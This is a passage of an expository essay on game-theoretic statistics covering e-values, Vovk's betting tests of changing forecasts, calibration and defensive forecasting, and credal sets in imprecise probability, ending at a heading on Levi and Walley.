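Statisticians have adapted this game to test hypotheses. They conventionally measure evidence with the p-value, which is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, the p-value for the hypothesis that it is fair is 2.8%, below the usual threshold of 5%. But this figure is valid only if the experimenter fixed the number of tosses in advance. Anyone who keeps tossing a fair coin and checks after each toss will eventually see a p-value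 below 5%.

The mistake is common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the results. It also describes a famous study of "power posing" whose team tested subjects in batches of about 25, 10, 7 and 5, checking the effect along the way. The lead author later disavowed the conclusion, partly for this reason.

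An e-value is the payoff of a bet that costs at most 1 dollar at the hypothesis's prices and cannot lose more than that dollar. Mathematically, it is the value of a nonnegative quantity whose expected value under the hypothesis is at most 1. The 7.5 in the example is an e-value against the fair coin. By Ville's inequality, an experimenter who rejects a hypothesis only when the bettor's capital reaches 20 dollars will reject a true one at most 5% of the time. This holds no matter when or why the experiment stops, so the experimenter is free to check the results along the way. By this standard, the 60 successes do not justify rejecting the fair coin, although the p-value was below 5%. If another 100 tosses brought another 60 successes, the same bettor would reach 56 dollars, which is enough to reject it.

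The example also shows why e-values are easy to combine. E-values from successive experiments can be multiplied, because a bettor can stake the winnings from the first experiment on the second. Several e-values from the same data can be averaged, which amounts to splitting the money among several bettors, as long as nobody chooses the split after seeing the data.

Testing gets harder when the hypothesis is a whole class of distributions. Ramdas and colleagues date the recent surge of interest to about 2017, when several general methods for such classes appeared. Exchangeability, the assumption behind conformal prediction, is particularly hard to test. The class is so wide that a bettor who sees each outcome as it comes has no bet that can make money and is also safe against every distribution in the class. One solution is to let the bettor see only part of the information. Another is to run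 a separate game against each distribution and report the poorest bettor's wealth. Either method lets an agent that relies on exchangeability watch for signs that the assumption has failed.

The method has since spread. The *Working Papers* of the main research group, at Rutgers and Royal Holloway, include a May 2026 paper by Vovk and Ruodu Wang on confidence intervals for causal effects, some of which allow for an open-ended number of observations. In the working papers of a sister group in Tokyo, Masayuki Kumon and colleagues bet against the Japan Meteorological Agency's rain forecasts, using a strategy based on logistic regression, and report good results. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) compares e-values with Bayes factors, likelihoods and p-values.

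### Forecasts that change without new data

P-values and e-values test forecasts against outcomes. Bets can also test how forecasts change, which matters for an agent that revises its beliefs by thinking.

The standard argument for Bayesian conditioning is a Dutch book over time, which the philosopher David Lewis worked out. For example, an agent might have a credence of 0.5 in rain on Wednesday given a dry Tuesday, but a publicly known policy of announcing 0.9 after a dry Tuesday. A bookmaker can then pay the agent 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains on Wednesday, with the sale cancelled if Tuesday is wet. If Tuesday is dry, the bookmaker sells the ticket back for 90 cents and makes 40 cents; otherwise the bookmaker breaks even.

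In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2024) objects that the argument assumes the agent has learned only what the model lists as an observation. A real weather forecaster knows much more on Tuesday morning than whether it rained on Monday, because data have come in from weather stations around the world. A forecaster with limited computing power may also reach new probabilities for the same events by processing old information further.

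Each morning, up to a last day N, Vovk lets Forecaster announce a new probability distribution over all the remaining outcomes. If Forecaster had to update by conditioning, the first distribution and the observed outcomes would determine all the later distributions. Vovk requires only that each distribution give every possible sequence of remaining outcomes a positive probability.

Skeptic cannot set up an ordinary Dutch book in this game, because nobody knows Tuesday's forecast before Tuesday. The nearest substitute is what Vovk calls a gratis gain, which is a profit from a betting scheme that could not have lost money in any play of the game. Vovk proves that there is never a gratis gain, however much the forecasts change.

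The proof supplies hidden information that would make the jumps reasonable. Suppose the conditional forecast for Wednesday's rain was 0.5 and the new forecast is 0.9. Suppose also that there was a 10% chance of a satellite image that would justify 0.9, and that without the image the forecast would have dropped to about 0.456. The average is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.456, or 0.5, which matches the old forecast. The same construction works for every jump in turn. Under the resulting model all bets are fair, so any scheme gains nothing on average. A scheme that also never loses cannot win in any play that has positive probability. The actual play has positive probability under the model, so the scheme cannot win in it.

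This doesn't refute Lewis, because Vovk's Skeptic has to be safe against every forecast the rules allow, while Lewis's bookmaker knows the agent's policy. An agent whose program can be inspected may be closer to Lewis's case. But for an agent whose revisions nobody can predict, avoiding sure losses doesn't restrict how today's forecasts relate to yesterday's.

Skeptic must therefore take some risk for the test to be useful. In Vovk's version, Skeptic buys tickets on complete sequences of outcomes at today's prices, sells them tomorrow at Forecaster's new prices, and buys again. Skeptic still cannot go into debt. A large final capital counts against the forecasts because Skeptic risked only a small initial sum.

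In this game, Skeptic gains from bets on the next outcome, as in the basic protocol, and from bets on the difference between the new forecast and the one that conditioning would have produced. This difference is zero if Forecaster conditions, and even a Forecaster who doesn't is safe from the second kind of bet as long as Skeptic can't predict the direction of the difference.

Suppose that every Monday Forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on Friday, and every Tuesday cuts it to 50%. Skeptic sells half a ticket on Monday for every dollar of capital and buys it back on Tuesday, earning 5%. In the worst case, Tuesday's price would be near 1 and Skeptic would lose 20% of the capital, so there is no risk of debt. After 52 weeks of the usual price drop, Skeptic has about 12.6 times the starting capital.

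The same test can apply to mathematics. A reasoner might give 2^67 − 1 a 50% chance of being prime on Monday and 1% on Tuesday, after running a calculation overnight. It has observed nothing new, so conditioning doesn't explain the change. In the betting game, the price has fallen, and a Skeptic who sold on Monday has made money once, at some risk. The reasoner fails the test only if it starts at 50% for many such numbers and revises nearly all of them downward, because Skeptic can then profit by selling every time. If a reasoner passes the test, its current forecasts match its later ones on average. In an appendix, Vovk describes a version without daily outcomes, in which Skeptic's capital depends only on how the prices move.

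This is a way to judge such a reasoner, but it gives the reasoner little help in finding good forecasts. Each morning's forecast must still be coherent, and a distribution over 30 yes-or-no outcomes takes more than a billion numbers. Vovk reduces this by limiting forecasts to a fixed number of days ahead, so that a week takes 127 numbers. Logical relations between outcomes cause a worse problem. If two outcomes are the answers to related mathematical questions, the positivity rule requires the reasoner to give positive probability even to combinations it has proved impossible. The theory of logical induction deals with such relations directly, using markets over logical sentences.

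Vovk also shows that forecasts which pass the test are useful for making decisions. Let an agent make N decisions, each of which has a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the next h outcomes. At each step it takes the decision with the smallest expected loss under the current forecast. For any ε below 0.3, one of two things must happen. Either the agent's total loss exceeds that of any rival series of decisions by less than

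2√(hN ln(1/ε)),

or a certain strategy for Skeptic multiplies its capital by at least 1/ε. With a million decisions and a horizon of a week, the agent's excess loss is below 0.012 per decision unless Skeptic has made a hundredfold profit. The horizon has to be short compared with N, because if all the decisions depended on one final outcome, a single surprise could make every one of them wrong. Vovk's reading of the theorem also assumes that the decisions don't affect the forecasts or the outcomes. An agent that acts on its environment usually violates that assumption.

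### Every bettor is a hypothesis

The basic protocol mentions no prior. Forecaster announces a number, and Skeptic bets. To see whether the need for a prior has really gone, let Forecaster follow a fixed distribution P, and let Kₙ be Skeptic's capital after a string x of n outcomes. Define

Q(x) = Kₙ × P(x).

Because the bets are fair, the capital after x is the average of the two possible capitals a day later, weighted by P's probabilities for the next outcome. Multiplying through by P(x) gives Q(x) = Q(x0) + Q(x1). Q is never negative, and it equals 1 before the first outcome. Q is therefore a probability distribution, and Skeptic's capital is

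Kₙ = Q(x) / P(x).

Every capital process against P has this form. Conversely, any distribution Q gives a betting strategy. If Q's probability for the next outcome is q and Forecaster's is p, Skeptic buys (q − p)/(p(1 − p)) tickets per dollar of capital. With q = 0.6 and p = 0.5 this is 0.4 tickets, which cost a fifth of the capital. In the first example, Skeptic bet as if the coin landed heads 60% of the time, and the 7.5 is the probability of the data under that hypothesis divided by its probability under Forecaster's.

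In *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009) identify the inverse of the bettor's capital as a Bayes factor, the number by which a Bayesian multiplies the prior odds of P against Q. A Bayesian who began with even odds would now have a credence of 88% in the 60% coin, and one who began with a credence of 1% would have 7%. Skeptic can report the 7.5 without any prior odds. The equivalence between capital and likelihood ratios extends to hypotheses that consist of many distributions. A capital process that is fair under all of them is a likelihood ratio against each one, with a different implied rival in each case (*Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, 2020).

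Skeptic may not believe Q but still has to choose it, and the same data can lead to different verdicts depending on the choice. A fifth of current capital is the best fixed stake for 60 successes, but only a Skeptic who chose it in advance could claim the full 7.5. A Skeptic unsure of the direction of the bias might put half the money on a 60% coin and half on a 40% coin, and would end with 3.7. One who spread the money evenly over all biases from 0 to 1 would end with 0.91, a small loss, and would have no evidence against the forecasts.

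Pooling bettors therefore requires starting weights, which work exactly as they do in a Bayesian mixture. If bettor j receives a share wⱼ of the money and bets on Qⱼ, the pooled capital is

Σ wⱼQⱼ(x) / P(x).

The bettors' combined capital is always at least wⱼ times what bettor j would have had by starting with the whole dollar, which is the dominance property again. A bettor who stakes everything and loses can never recover, just as a hypothesis that assigned probability zero to the observed data can never regain credence.

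If we pool every hypothesis on Solomonoff's list, using his weights, the numerator becomes the universal mixture ξ(x), and the universal bettor's capital is ξ(x)/P(x). (A semimeasure on the list corresponds to a bettor who throws some money away.) The logarithm of this capital is Forecaster's regret against the mixture, measured by the logarithmic loss used for Solomonoff's theorem. If a bettor has a 100-bit program, the universal bettor has at least 2^(−100) times that bettor's capital. If the simple bettor doubles its money every day, the universal bettor is sure to at least break even after 100 days.

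The universal bettor has the same guarantee as before, but also the same problems. Changing the universal machine changes the weights, perhaps by a factor of 2^100, which can determine whether a million observations refute a Forecaster. The bettor also isn't computable. Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla credit Ville with the idea of averaging strategies to get a more or less universal test, and propose a practical version that pools strategies for testing selected classical laws, though someone has to select the laws and divide the money among them.

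### What the betting game still adds

In a Bayesian agent, the weights determine the forecasts, whereas in the betting game they determine how soon Skeptic notices a fault in forecasts from any source, such as a physical theory, a neural network or a committee. Bad weights delay the discovery, and Skeptic may never notice a fault that none of the bettors can exploit.

Forecaster also commits to much less than a Bayesian does. In the basic protocol, Forecaster gives one probability a day and never has to say what it would have forecast if earlier outcomes had been different. Quantum mechanics, for example, gives probabilities for the result of a measurement once the experimenter has chosen what to measure, but none for the choice. A prior over the whole history would have to include the experimenter's choices, or at least assume that some unknown distribution governs them. Likewise, an agent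 can forecast the results of its own decisions without assigning probabilities to the decisions.

Forecaster does not have to name a single price. *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman, 2020) starts from forecasts that give only upper and lower expectations, which correspond to sets of distributions. It then prices any payoff at the least starting capital that guarantees it.

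Betting can sometimes settle disputes of the kind Neth raised about approximations to Solomonoff's prior. Suppose one forecaster always gives zero a probability of one half, while another also allows for an endless run of zeros. If only zeros come, a bettor who stakes everything on zero each day turns 1 dollar into 1,024 in ten days against the first forecaster, but never reaches 2 dollars against the second. Vovk gives a general theorem of this kind, for forecasts of the infinite future, in the papers of the Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group. By this theorem, either the two forecasters' predictions converge or betting discredits at least one of the forecasters. The theorem concerns the long run, so it doesn't settle what to predict after ten zeros.

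Reality can react to forecasts in this game. It can play Putnam's sequence, which always takes a value to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most one half, or act like the road builder who avoids the route on the map. The law of large numbers holds in both cases. But a Skeptic who knows how Reality is playing can stake everything on the less likely outcome and at least double the capital every day, reaching a million dollars within 20 days. The theory therefore allows for worlds in which forecasters fail, and by its standard their forecasts there are bad. Some forecasting methods keep Skeptic from profiting even in such worlds, but they have to randomize their forecasts or restrict Skeptic's bets.

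## Calibration: forecasts that match frequencies on any sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if its forecasts agree with frequencies. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Unlike von Mises's definition of probability, this doesn't require a long series of similar events. The forecaster can face a different question every day, and we group the questions afterwards by the forecasts they received. In the betting game, calibration protects Forecaster from a Skeptic who looks for forecasts that are regularly too high or too low. Some methods provide this protection on every sequence of outcomes, even if an opponent reads each forecast before picking the outcome.

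### The Bayesian's certainty

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent Bayesian is certain of being calibrated. The Bayesian has a prior over everything it might observe, and each day it announces the probability of rain tomorrow, conditional on what it has observed so far. An examiner picks days to check, choosing each one before seeing its weather. The rule might be to pick every Tuesday, every day after two wet ones, or every day with a forecast near 70%. If the examiner picks infinitely many days, then with probability 1 under the Bayesian's prior, the difference between the frequency of rain on those days and the average forecast for them converges to zero.

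The proof is short. Let y be 1 on a wet day and 0 on a dry one, and let p be the forecast. According to the Bayesian's own prior, the error y − p has an expected value of zero each day, whatever happened before. Divide the error on the first selected day by 1, the error on the second by 2, and so on, and keep a running total. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the total never exceeds

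¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41.

In a fair game, a total with bounded variance converges to a finite value with probability 1. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the average error tends to zero.

The "probability 1" is the Bayesian's own, so it is only as reliable as the prior. In a comment on the paper, Joseph Kadane imagines someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but will probably be wrong within days. The agent that considers only a 30% coin and a 70% coin has a less obvious version of the same problem. If the coin is fair, the agent's forecasts are nearly always close to 0.3 or 0.7, and heads come up half the time in both cases. The agent remains certain that the frequencies will eventually match its forecasts, however long this continues.

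The obvious remedy is to recalibrate. A forecaster who notices that only 20% of its 30% forecasts came true could start saying 20% instead. Dawid points out that this is incoherent. The forecaster already had the whole record when it arrived at 30%, so conditioning has taken the record into account, and a switch to 20% would mean holding two different probabilities on the same information. (The argument depends on feedback. If the forecaster doesn't learn the earlier outcomes, coherence guarantees an expectation of calibration only under further conditions, as Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, explain.)

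Dawid concluded that people should treat their own priors as doctors treat a statistical system for medical diagnosis, using them while they seem to work and replacing them once their record turns bad. He admitted that this is incoherent too, and that it might not improve forecasts. Kadane replied that someone who had really written down such a prior would already have decided how to respond to every possible observation and future theory, so they would have no reason to change anything. Also, no finite record contradicts a claim about a limit. *The calibration question* (1984) goes further and denies that a limiting frequency has any bearing on the probability of a single event.

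Kadane's reply works for an agent that listed everything. For any other agent, a long record of bad forecasts is evidence that the list left something out, and coherence provides no way to act on that evidence.

### A sequence that defeats every deterministic forecaster

Dawid doubted that any prior could be calibrated on every possible sequence but did not rule it out. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes 1985) showed that none can be. In Oakes's example, the probability of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For instance, if rain has a 30% probability whenever the forecast is 70%, it rains on about 30% of the days with that forecast.

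Dawid found a version that doesn't involve chance, which V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, restates. Reality follows the rule

yₙ = 1 if pₙ < 0.5, and yₙ = 0 otherwise.

One rule for generating a sequence makes the next outcome 1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Either the forecasts below 0.5 or the remaining forecasts must form an infinite group, and within any such group the frequency of 1s differs from the average forecast by at least one half. The rule is nearly the same as Putnam's, and it defeats any method, Bayesian or not, that computes a definite forecast from past data.

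But the counterexample requires Reality to respond in opposite ways to forecasts of 0.4999999 and 0.5, and an examiner has to distinguish the same two forecasts to expose the failure. The two ways to escape the counterexample both make use of this need for precision.

### Randomized forecasts

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can almost surely be calibrated on every sequence by picking its forecasts partly at random. Reality may know the probability of each possible forecast, but must choose the outcome before Forecaster draws one.

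V'yugin gives a proof, due to Vovk and Shafer, that such a strategy exists. Suppose that Reality had to reveal first the probability q with which it will produce a 1. Forecaster would announce q, and a Skeptic who buys S(q) tickets at that price would have an expected gain of

S(q) × (q − q) = 0.

In the real game, Forecaster has to move first. But according to John von Neumann's minimax theorem, moving first is no disadvantage in this kind of game if the players can randomize. Forecaster can therefore randomize in a way that keeps Skeptic's expected gain as close to zero as we like, whichever outcome Reality chooses.

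Forecaster needs very little randomness. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk 2007) shows that for yes-or-no questions, Forecaster only has to randomize between two forecasts, which can be as close together as we like. For example, a forecaster who has arrived at 0.89 and wants to announce multiples of 0.05 can say 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2, which averages 0.89. A fixed grid leaves some error, however. V'yugin proves that if the grid points are Δ apart, Reality can keep pushing the calibration error back up to at least Δ/4, which is a quarter of a percentage point when forecasts are in whole percentages.

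The guarantee also requires that Reality cannot predict the draw. An opponent who knows the state of the forecaster's random number generator can use Dawid's rule again.

### Defensive forecasting

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, keep the forecasts deterministic and restrict Skeptic instead. Before each day's forecast, Skeptic announces a rule S that gives the number of tickets S(p) to buy at each possible price p, with negative numbers meaning sales. The rule must be continuous, so that a small change in the forecast changes the stake only slightly. Once the forecast p and the outcome y are known, Skeptic gains S(p)(y − p).

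Their main lemma is that Forecaster can always find a price at which Skeptic gains nothing, whatever the outcome. There are three cases:

1. If S(p) is zero for some p, Forecaster announces that p, and Skeptic makes no bet.
2. If S(p) is positive for every p, Forecaster announces 1. Skeptic then pays a full dollar for tickets that return at most a dollar.
3. If S(p) is negative for every p, Forecaster announces 0. Skeptic then gives tickets away and can only lose.

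No other case is possible because, by the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another must be zero somewhere in between.

Forecaster looks for a price at which Skeptic wants neither to buy nor to sell. A Skeptic who exploits Dawid's sequence buys one ticket at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any price of 0.5 or above. This rule jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through zero, so the lemma doesn't cover it. Randomizing solves the problem because a discontinuous rule, averaged over two neighboring forecasts, behaves like a continuous one. Vovk uses this to derive the randomized method from the continuous one, which Leonid Levin had essentially discovered in 1976.

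To turn the lemma into a method for calibrated forecasting, we need a Skeptic who would get rich from miscalibration. Such a Skeptic uses the strategy that proved the law of large numbers, with separate accounts for each narrow band of forecasts, say those near 0.7. The stakes fade to zero at the edges of the band to keep the rule continuous. If Forecaster never lets the total capital grow, the gap between forecasts and outcomes has to become small in every band that keeps receiving forecasts. (Logical inductors owe their calibration to a similar argument about traders.)

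In *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, Vovk works out how fast the forecasts become calibrated under a refined version of the method. If 100,000 of a million forecasts fall between 0.65 and 0.75, and the edges of that band are blurred by 0.01, then the average outcome in the band is within 6 percentage points of the average forecast, whatever outcomes Reality chose. With a hundred times as many forecasts, it is within 0.6 points.

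### Correcting past errors, round by round

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) presents the method as bookkeeping of past errors, without a Skeptic. In the simplest example, the only goal is for the average forecast to match the average outcome. The forecaster adds up the errors y − p so far. If the sum is positive, the forecasts have been too low, so the forecaster next forecasts 1. Otherwise the forecaster forecasts 0.

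If the first forecast is 0, this rule always repeats the previous outcome. The forecasts for T rounds are then 0 followed by the first T − 1 outcomes, so the sum of the outcomes minus the sum of the forecasts equals the last outcome. The average error is therefore at most 1/T. Perdomo and Recht point out that no method can guarantee an error below 1/(2T), because the last outcome arrives after the last forecast.

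Against Dawid's adversary, this rule forecasts 0, 1, 0, 1, … and the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Every forecast is completely wrong, but the errors alternate in sign, so their average is exactly zero after any even number of rounds.

A better forecaster needs more tests. A test is a continuous function of the forecast and of whatever data came with the question, and it determines how much each error counts. Write Φ(p) for the list of all the tests' values at the forecast p, and keep a running total for each test:

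V = Σ (y − p) Φ(p).

Before each new forecast, define S(p) as the sum of the products of these totals with the tests' values at p, in short S(p) = V · Φ(p). This is Skeptic's rule in another form. The forecaster looks for a p at which S(p) is zero, by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1, and falls back on 1 or 0 if there is none. After the outcome, the squared length of the list of totals is

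|V|² + 2(y − p)S(p) + (y − p)²|Φ(p)|².

By the lemma, the middle term is never positive. The last term is at most M², where M is the greatest length that Φ(p) can have. The squared length therefore grows by at most M² per round, and is at most M²T after T rounds. Taking the square root and dividing by T, we find that the average errors, taken together, are at most

M/√T.

Now suppose a forecaster with two tests plays against the adversary. The first test is the constant 1. The second is 2p − 1, which gives errors positive weight when the forecast is above 0.5 and negative weight when it is below. If A and B are the running totals of the errors weighted by the first and second tests, then S(p) = A + (2p − 1)B. The forecaster starts with 0.5.

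| Round | A before | B before | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −1.38 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.34 | −1.48 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.27 | −1.62 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.31 | −1.72 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.28 | −1.83 | 0.42 | 1 |

In round 2, S(p) is −0.5 for every p, so the forecast is 0. In round 3, S(p) is 0.5 − (2p − 1), which is zero at p = 0.75.

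The forecasts approach 0.5 from both sides and are about 0.0025 away from it by round 10,000. They must do this because the adversary always gives the error the opposite sign to 2p − 1, so B becomes more negative whenever the forecast differs from 0.5. If the forecasts stayed at least some fixed distance away, the magnitude of B would grow in proportion to T, but the bound allows it to grow only in proportion to √T.

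The adversary still places every 1 after a forecast below 0.5. But Vovk and colleagues note that an observer who reads the forecasts with limited precision cannot detect this. The observer sees a long run of forecasts near 0.5, half of them followed by a 1.

### Outcome indistinguishability

Suppose a café owner decides each day how many of 100 chairs to put outside. A chair earns 1 dollar on a dry day and costs 1 dollar on a wet one. If p is the forecast probability of rain, the owner puts out 100(1 − p) chairs. The owner can compute each day's expected profit from the forecast alone, as if rain had probability p. With the two tests above, the bound guarantees that the average actual profit over 10,000 days will be within 2 dollars a day of the average expected profit, even if an adversary chooses the weather to make the café lose money.

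The reason is that any quantity that depends on the forecast and a yes-or-no outcome can be written as

f(p, y) = f(p, 0) + y × [f(p, 1) − f(p, 0)].

The gap between the actual and expected averages is therefore the average of (y − p) times the expression in brackets. For the café, the bracket is −200(1 − p), a combination of the tests 1 and 2p − 1. The forecaster has made the average errors on those tests small, so the gap is small too. For every quantity whose bracket is a combination of the chosen tests, the record looks as if chance had drawn each outcome with the probability the forecaster announced. Perdomo and Recht call this outcome indistinguishability, a term from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues.

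This makes the forecasts useful for decisions. Suppose an agent always takes the action with the smallest expected loss under the forecast. Its actual total loss is close to its total expected loss, which is no greater than that of any fixed action. The fixed action's expected loss is in turn close to its actual loss. For losses between 0 and 1, Perdomo and Recht obtain a regret of at most 2√(2T) against the best fixed action over T decisions, which is less than 0.003 per decision when T is one million.

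This argument requires the loss from the chosen action to vary continuously with the forecast. The café owner's best policy violates this requirement, because it puts out all 100 chairs if p is below 0.5 and none otherwise. If 1 stands for rain, Dawid's adversary then makes it rain every time the chairs are out. The forecasts all lie near 0.5 and imply an average profit of about zero, but the café loses about 50 dollars a day. The owner would do better never to put out a chair. One solution is to reduce the number of chairs gradually as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51, and to add a test for this new policy. The change lowers the expected profit, calculated from the forecasts, by at most 25 cents a day.

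As with the theorem about decisions in the betting game, low regret doesn't show that the agent chose well if its actions affect later outcomes.

### Calibration without insight

None of these guarantees requires the forecaster to know anything about the future. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …, a constant forecast of one half satisfies the law of large numbers and is perfectly calibrated. A weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is also calibrated. Vovk says that such forecasts lack resolution, meaning they don't respond to the relevant data. More data and more tests fix this. If each question is labeled as odd- or even-numbered, and the tests use the label, the forecaster has to match the frequencies for odd and even rounds separately, so its forecasts on the sequence above will approach 1, 0, 1, 0, ….

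Some guarantees don't require looking at the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster must announce an upper limit for each day's temperature and wants 95% of the days to stay below it. Perdomo and Recht describe a rule that keeps count of the successes. If the success rate so far is 95% or less, the rule announces the highest possible temperature, which always succeeds. Otherwise it announces the lowest, which always fails. After T days, the gap between the success rate and 95% is at most on the order of 1/T. Perdomo and Recht add that this has nothing to do with measuring uncertainty.

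A forecaster can be better calibrated than the true probabilities. For a fair coin the true probability of heads is always 0.5, and after 10,000 tosses the number of heads typically differs from the expected 5,000 by about 50. Suppose a forecaster instead repeats the last outcome, giving heads probability 1 after heads and 0 after tails. The sum of its forecasts never differs from the number of heads by more than 1. Vovk calls this the puzzle of the iterated logarithm. True probabilities are surely more useful than contrived ones, so they must be better in some other respect, but Vovk does not know which. The forecaster who repeats the last outcome is easy to beat by betting, because it offers free tickets on heads after every tails. A Skeptic who takes them wins on about half of all heads and gets rich. It is much harder to find a winning bet against methods that pass a wide range of tests.

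Such methods can also produce sensible forecasts in practice. Vovk and colleagues ran one on 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. During the coin tosses, its forecasts were almost identical to those of Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the frequency of ones so far. When the zeros began, its forecasts fell fairly quickly. When the ones began, they rose again, but stayed near 0.5 for a while.

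### Tests in place of a prior

Defensive forecasting doesn't use a prior over sequences, but someone has to choose the tests and how much each one counts. In Vovk's version, they do this by choosing a kernel, a function that measures how similar two occasions are, given their forecasts and data. The forecaster corrects today's forecast mainly for errors on similar past occasions. Choosing a kernel therefore raises the reference class problem again, because it requires deciding, for example, how similar a humid Tuesday in May is to a humid Sunday in June.

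The kernel also gives each test a size, and the bound on the test's total error is proportional to that size. A test for a band of forecasts with edges ten times as sharp is about three times as large, so it takes about ten times as many forecasts to reach the same average error. A large size multiplies a bound that keeps growing in proportion to √T, whereas a low weight w in a Bayesian mixture adds at most ln(1/w) to the total regret, however long the sequence. Vovk proves that, if the data stay within a bounded range, a single method can bring the average error to zero on every continuous test, and that many different kernels achieve this. The choice among these kernels then affects only how soon the errors become small, but, like the choice of universal machine, it still matters to someone who needs a forecast now.

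In one important case, the prior comes back exactly. In prediction with expert advice, N experts announce forecasts each day, and the forecaster tries to do almost as well as the best of them. Let the loss be −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome, as in Solomonoff's theorem. Perdomo and Recht's method weights each expert according to its past performance, and with this loss the weights turn out to be proportional to the probability that each expert gave to all the data so far. If q is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts for today, the function whose root the method seeks is

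S(p) = q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p),

which is zero only at p = q. The forecast is therefore the one that a Bayesian would make after starting with a prior of 1/N on each expert. The regret is at most ln N, which is the Bayesian bound ln(1/w) with w = 1/N. For experts with unequal starting weights, the same argument gives ln(1/w) for each of them, and if the experts are Solomonoff's hypotheses with Solomonoff's weights, the forecaster is the universal mixture.

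Unlike ordinary averaging, the search for a root can handle experts who see the forecast and respond to it, and Perdomo and Recht's bounds still hold. Suppose that a single expert thinks the probability of a bank run is 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. Conditioning on past data doesn't tell the forecaster which p to publish, because that probability depends on p. The search finds 0.4, the only forecast that agrees with the expert once it is public. This works as long as the expert's opinion varies continuously with the forecast. If the expert predicts that Reality will always do the opposite of the forecast, no forecast agrees with the expert, and the forecaster has to randomize.

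The outcomes can also be mathematical. A forecaster could announce a probability that each digit of π is a 7 before computing it. If the tests covered every band of forecasts and the forecaster gave enough digits a 10% probability, about a tenth of those digits would be 7s. Von Mises's theory could not support such forecasts, but here the only selection rules that matter are those included among the tests. However, calibration doesn't make forecasts for related statements consistent with each other. A forecaster could give 60% to a conjecture and 60% to its negation, and no test of past forecasts would detect the mistake while the conjecture remained open.

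Using a universal test of randomness, which covers all the tests, avoids having to choose among them. Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* describes how Kolmogorov's school constructed such a test and how Levin proved in 1976 that some forecasting strategy passes it on every sequence of outcomes. Levin's forecaster needs no assumptions about Reality, but like Solomonoff's mixture, it is not computable. For a wide class of forecasting games, each computable law of probability has a computable forecaster that satisfies it on every sequence, but someone must first choose the law.

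## Imprecise probability: belief as a set of distributions

Calibrated forecasters and the Forecaster of the basic betting game announce a single probability for each event. Imprecise probability drops this requirement and represents an agent's beliefs as a set of probability distributions. An agent that can't justify choosing one prior over the others might then be able to keep them all.

A single prior can commit an agent to very specific preferences between bets. Suppose we are about to toss a coin from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias, and we know nothing else about it. Bayesians often choose a uniform prior over the biases. *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) quotes an objection by the philosopher James Joyce. The uniform prior gives a probability of 17/101 to fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses, which is slightly more than the 1/6 probability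 of rolling a one with a fair die. An agent with this prior should therefore prefer a bet on fewer than 17 heads to a bet on the die. Joyce doubts that anyone knows enough about the coin to justify that preference.

### Credal sets and prices

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the idea with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. The urn holds 90 marbles, 30 of them red and the other 60 blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The natural credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and divides the remaining 2/3 between blue and yellow.

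The lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value over all the distributions in the set, and the upper expectation is the largest. For a credal set C and a payoff f,

lower expectation of f = min E_p(f), upper expectation of f = max E_p(f), over all p in C.

A ticket that pays 1 dollar if the next marble is blue has a lower expectation of 0 and an upper expectation of 2/3.

The statistician Peter Walley read these numbers as prices. The lower expectation is the highest price at which the agent is committed to buying the ticket, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which it is committed to selling. At prices in between, it need not trade. A Bayesian has one price for both, so it is always willing to either buy or sell. The gap between the two prices doesn't expose the agent to a Dutch book. Every trade it accepts has an expected value of at least zero under every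 distribution in the set, so no combination of these trades can lose for certain.

The set holds more information than the separate intervals. The agent will pay nothing for a ticket on blue alone or on yellow alone, but it will pay 67 cents for both tickets together, because every distribution in the set gives the two colors a combined probability of 2/3.

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Ranking bets by their lower expectations fits both, since red has 1/3 against 0 for blue, and "blue or yellow" has 2/3 against 1/3 for "red or yellow". This doesn't prove that such people hold credal sets, because they may instead suspect that whoever offers the bet on blue has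 rigged the urn.

### Levi and Walley

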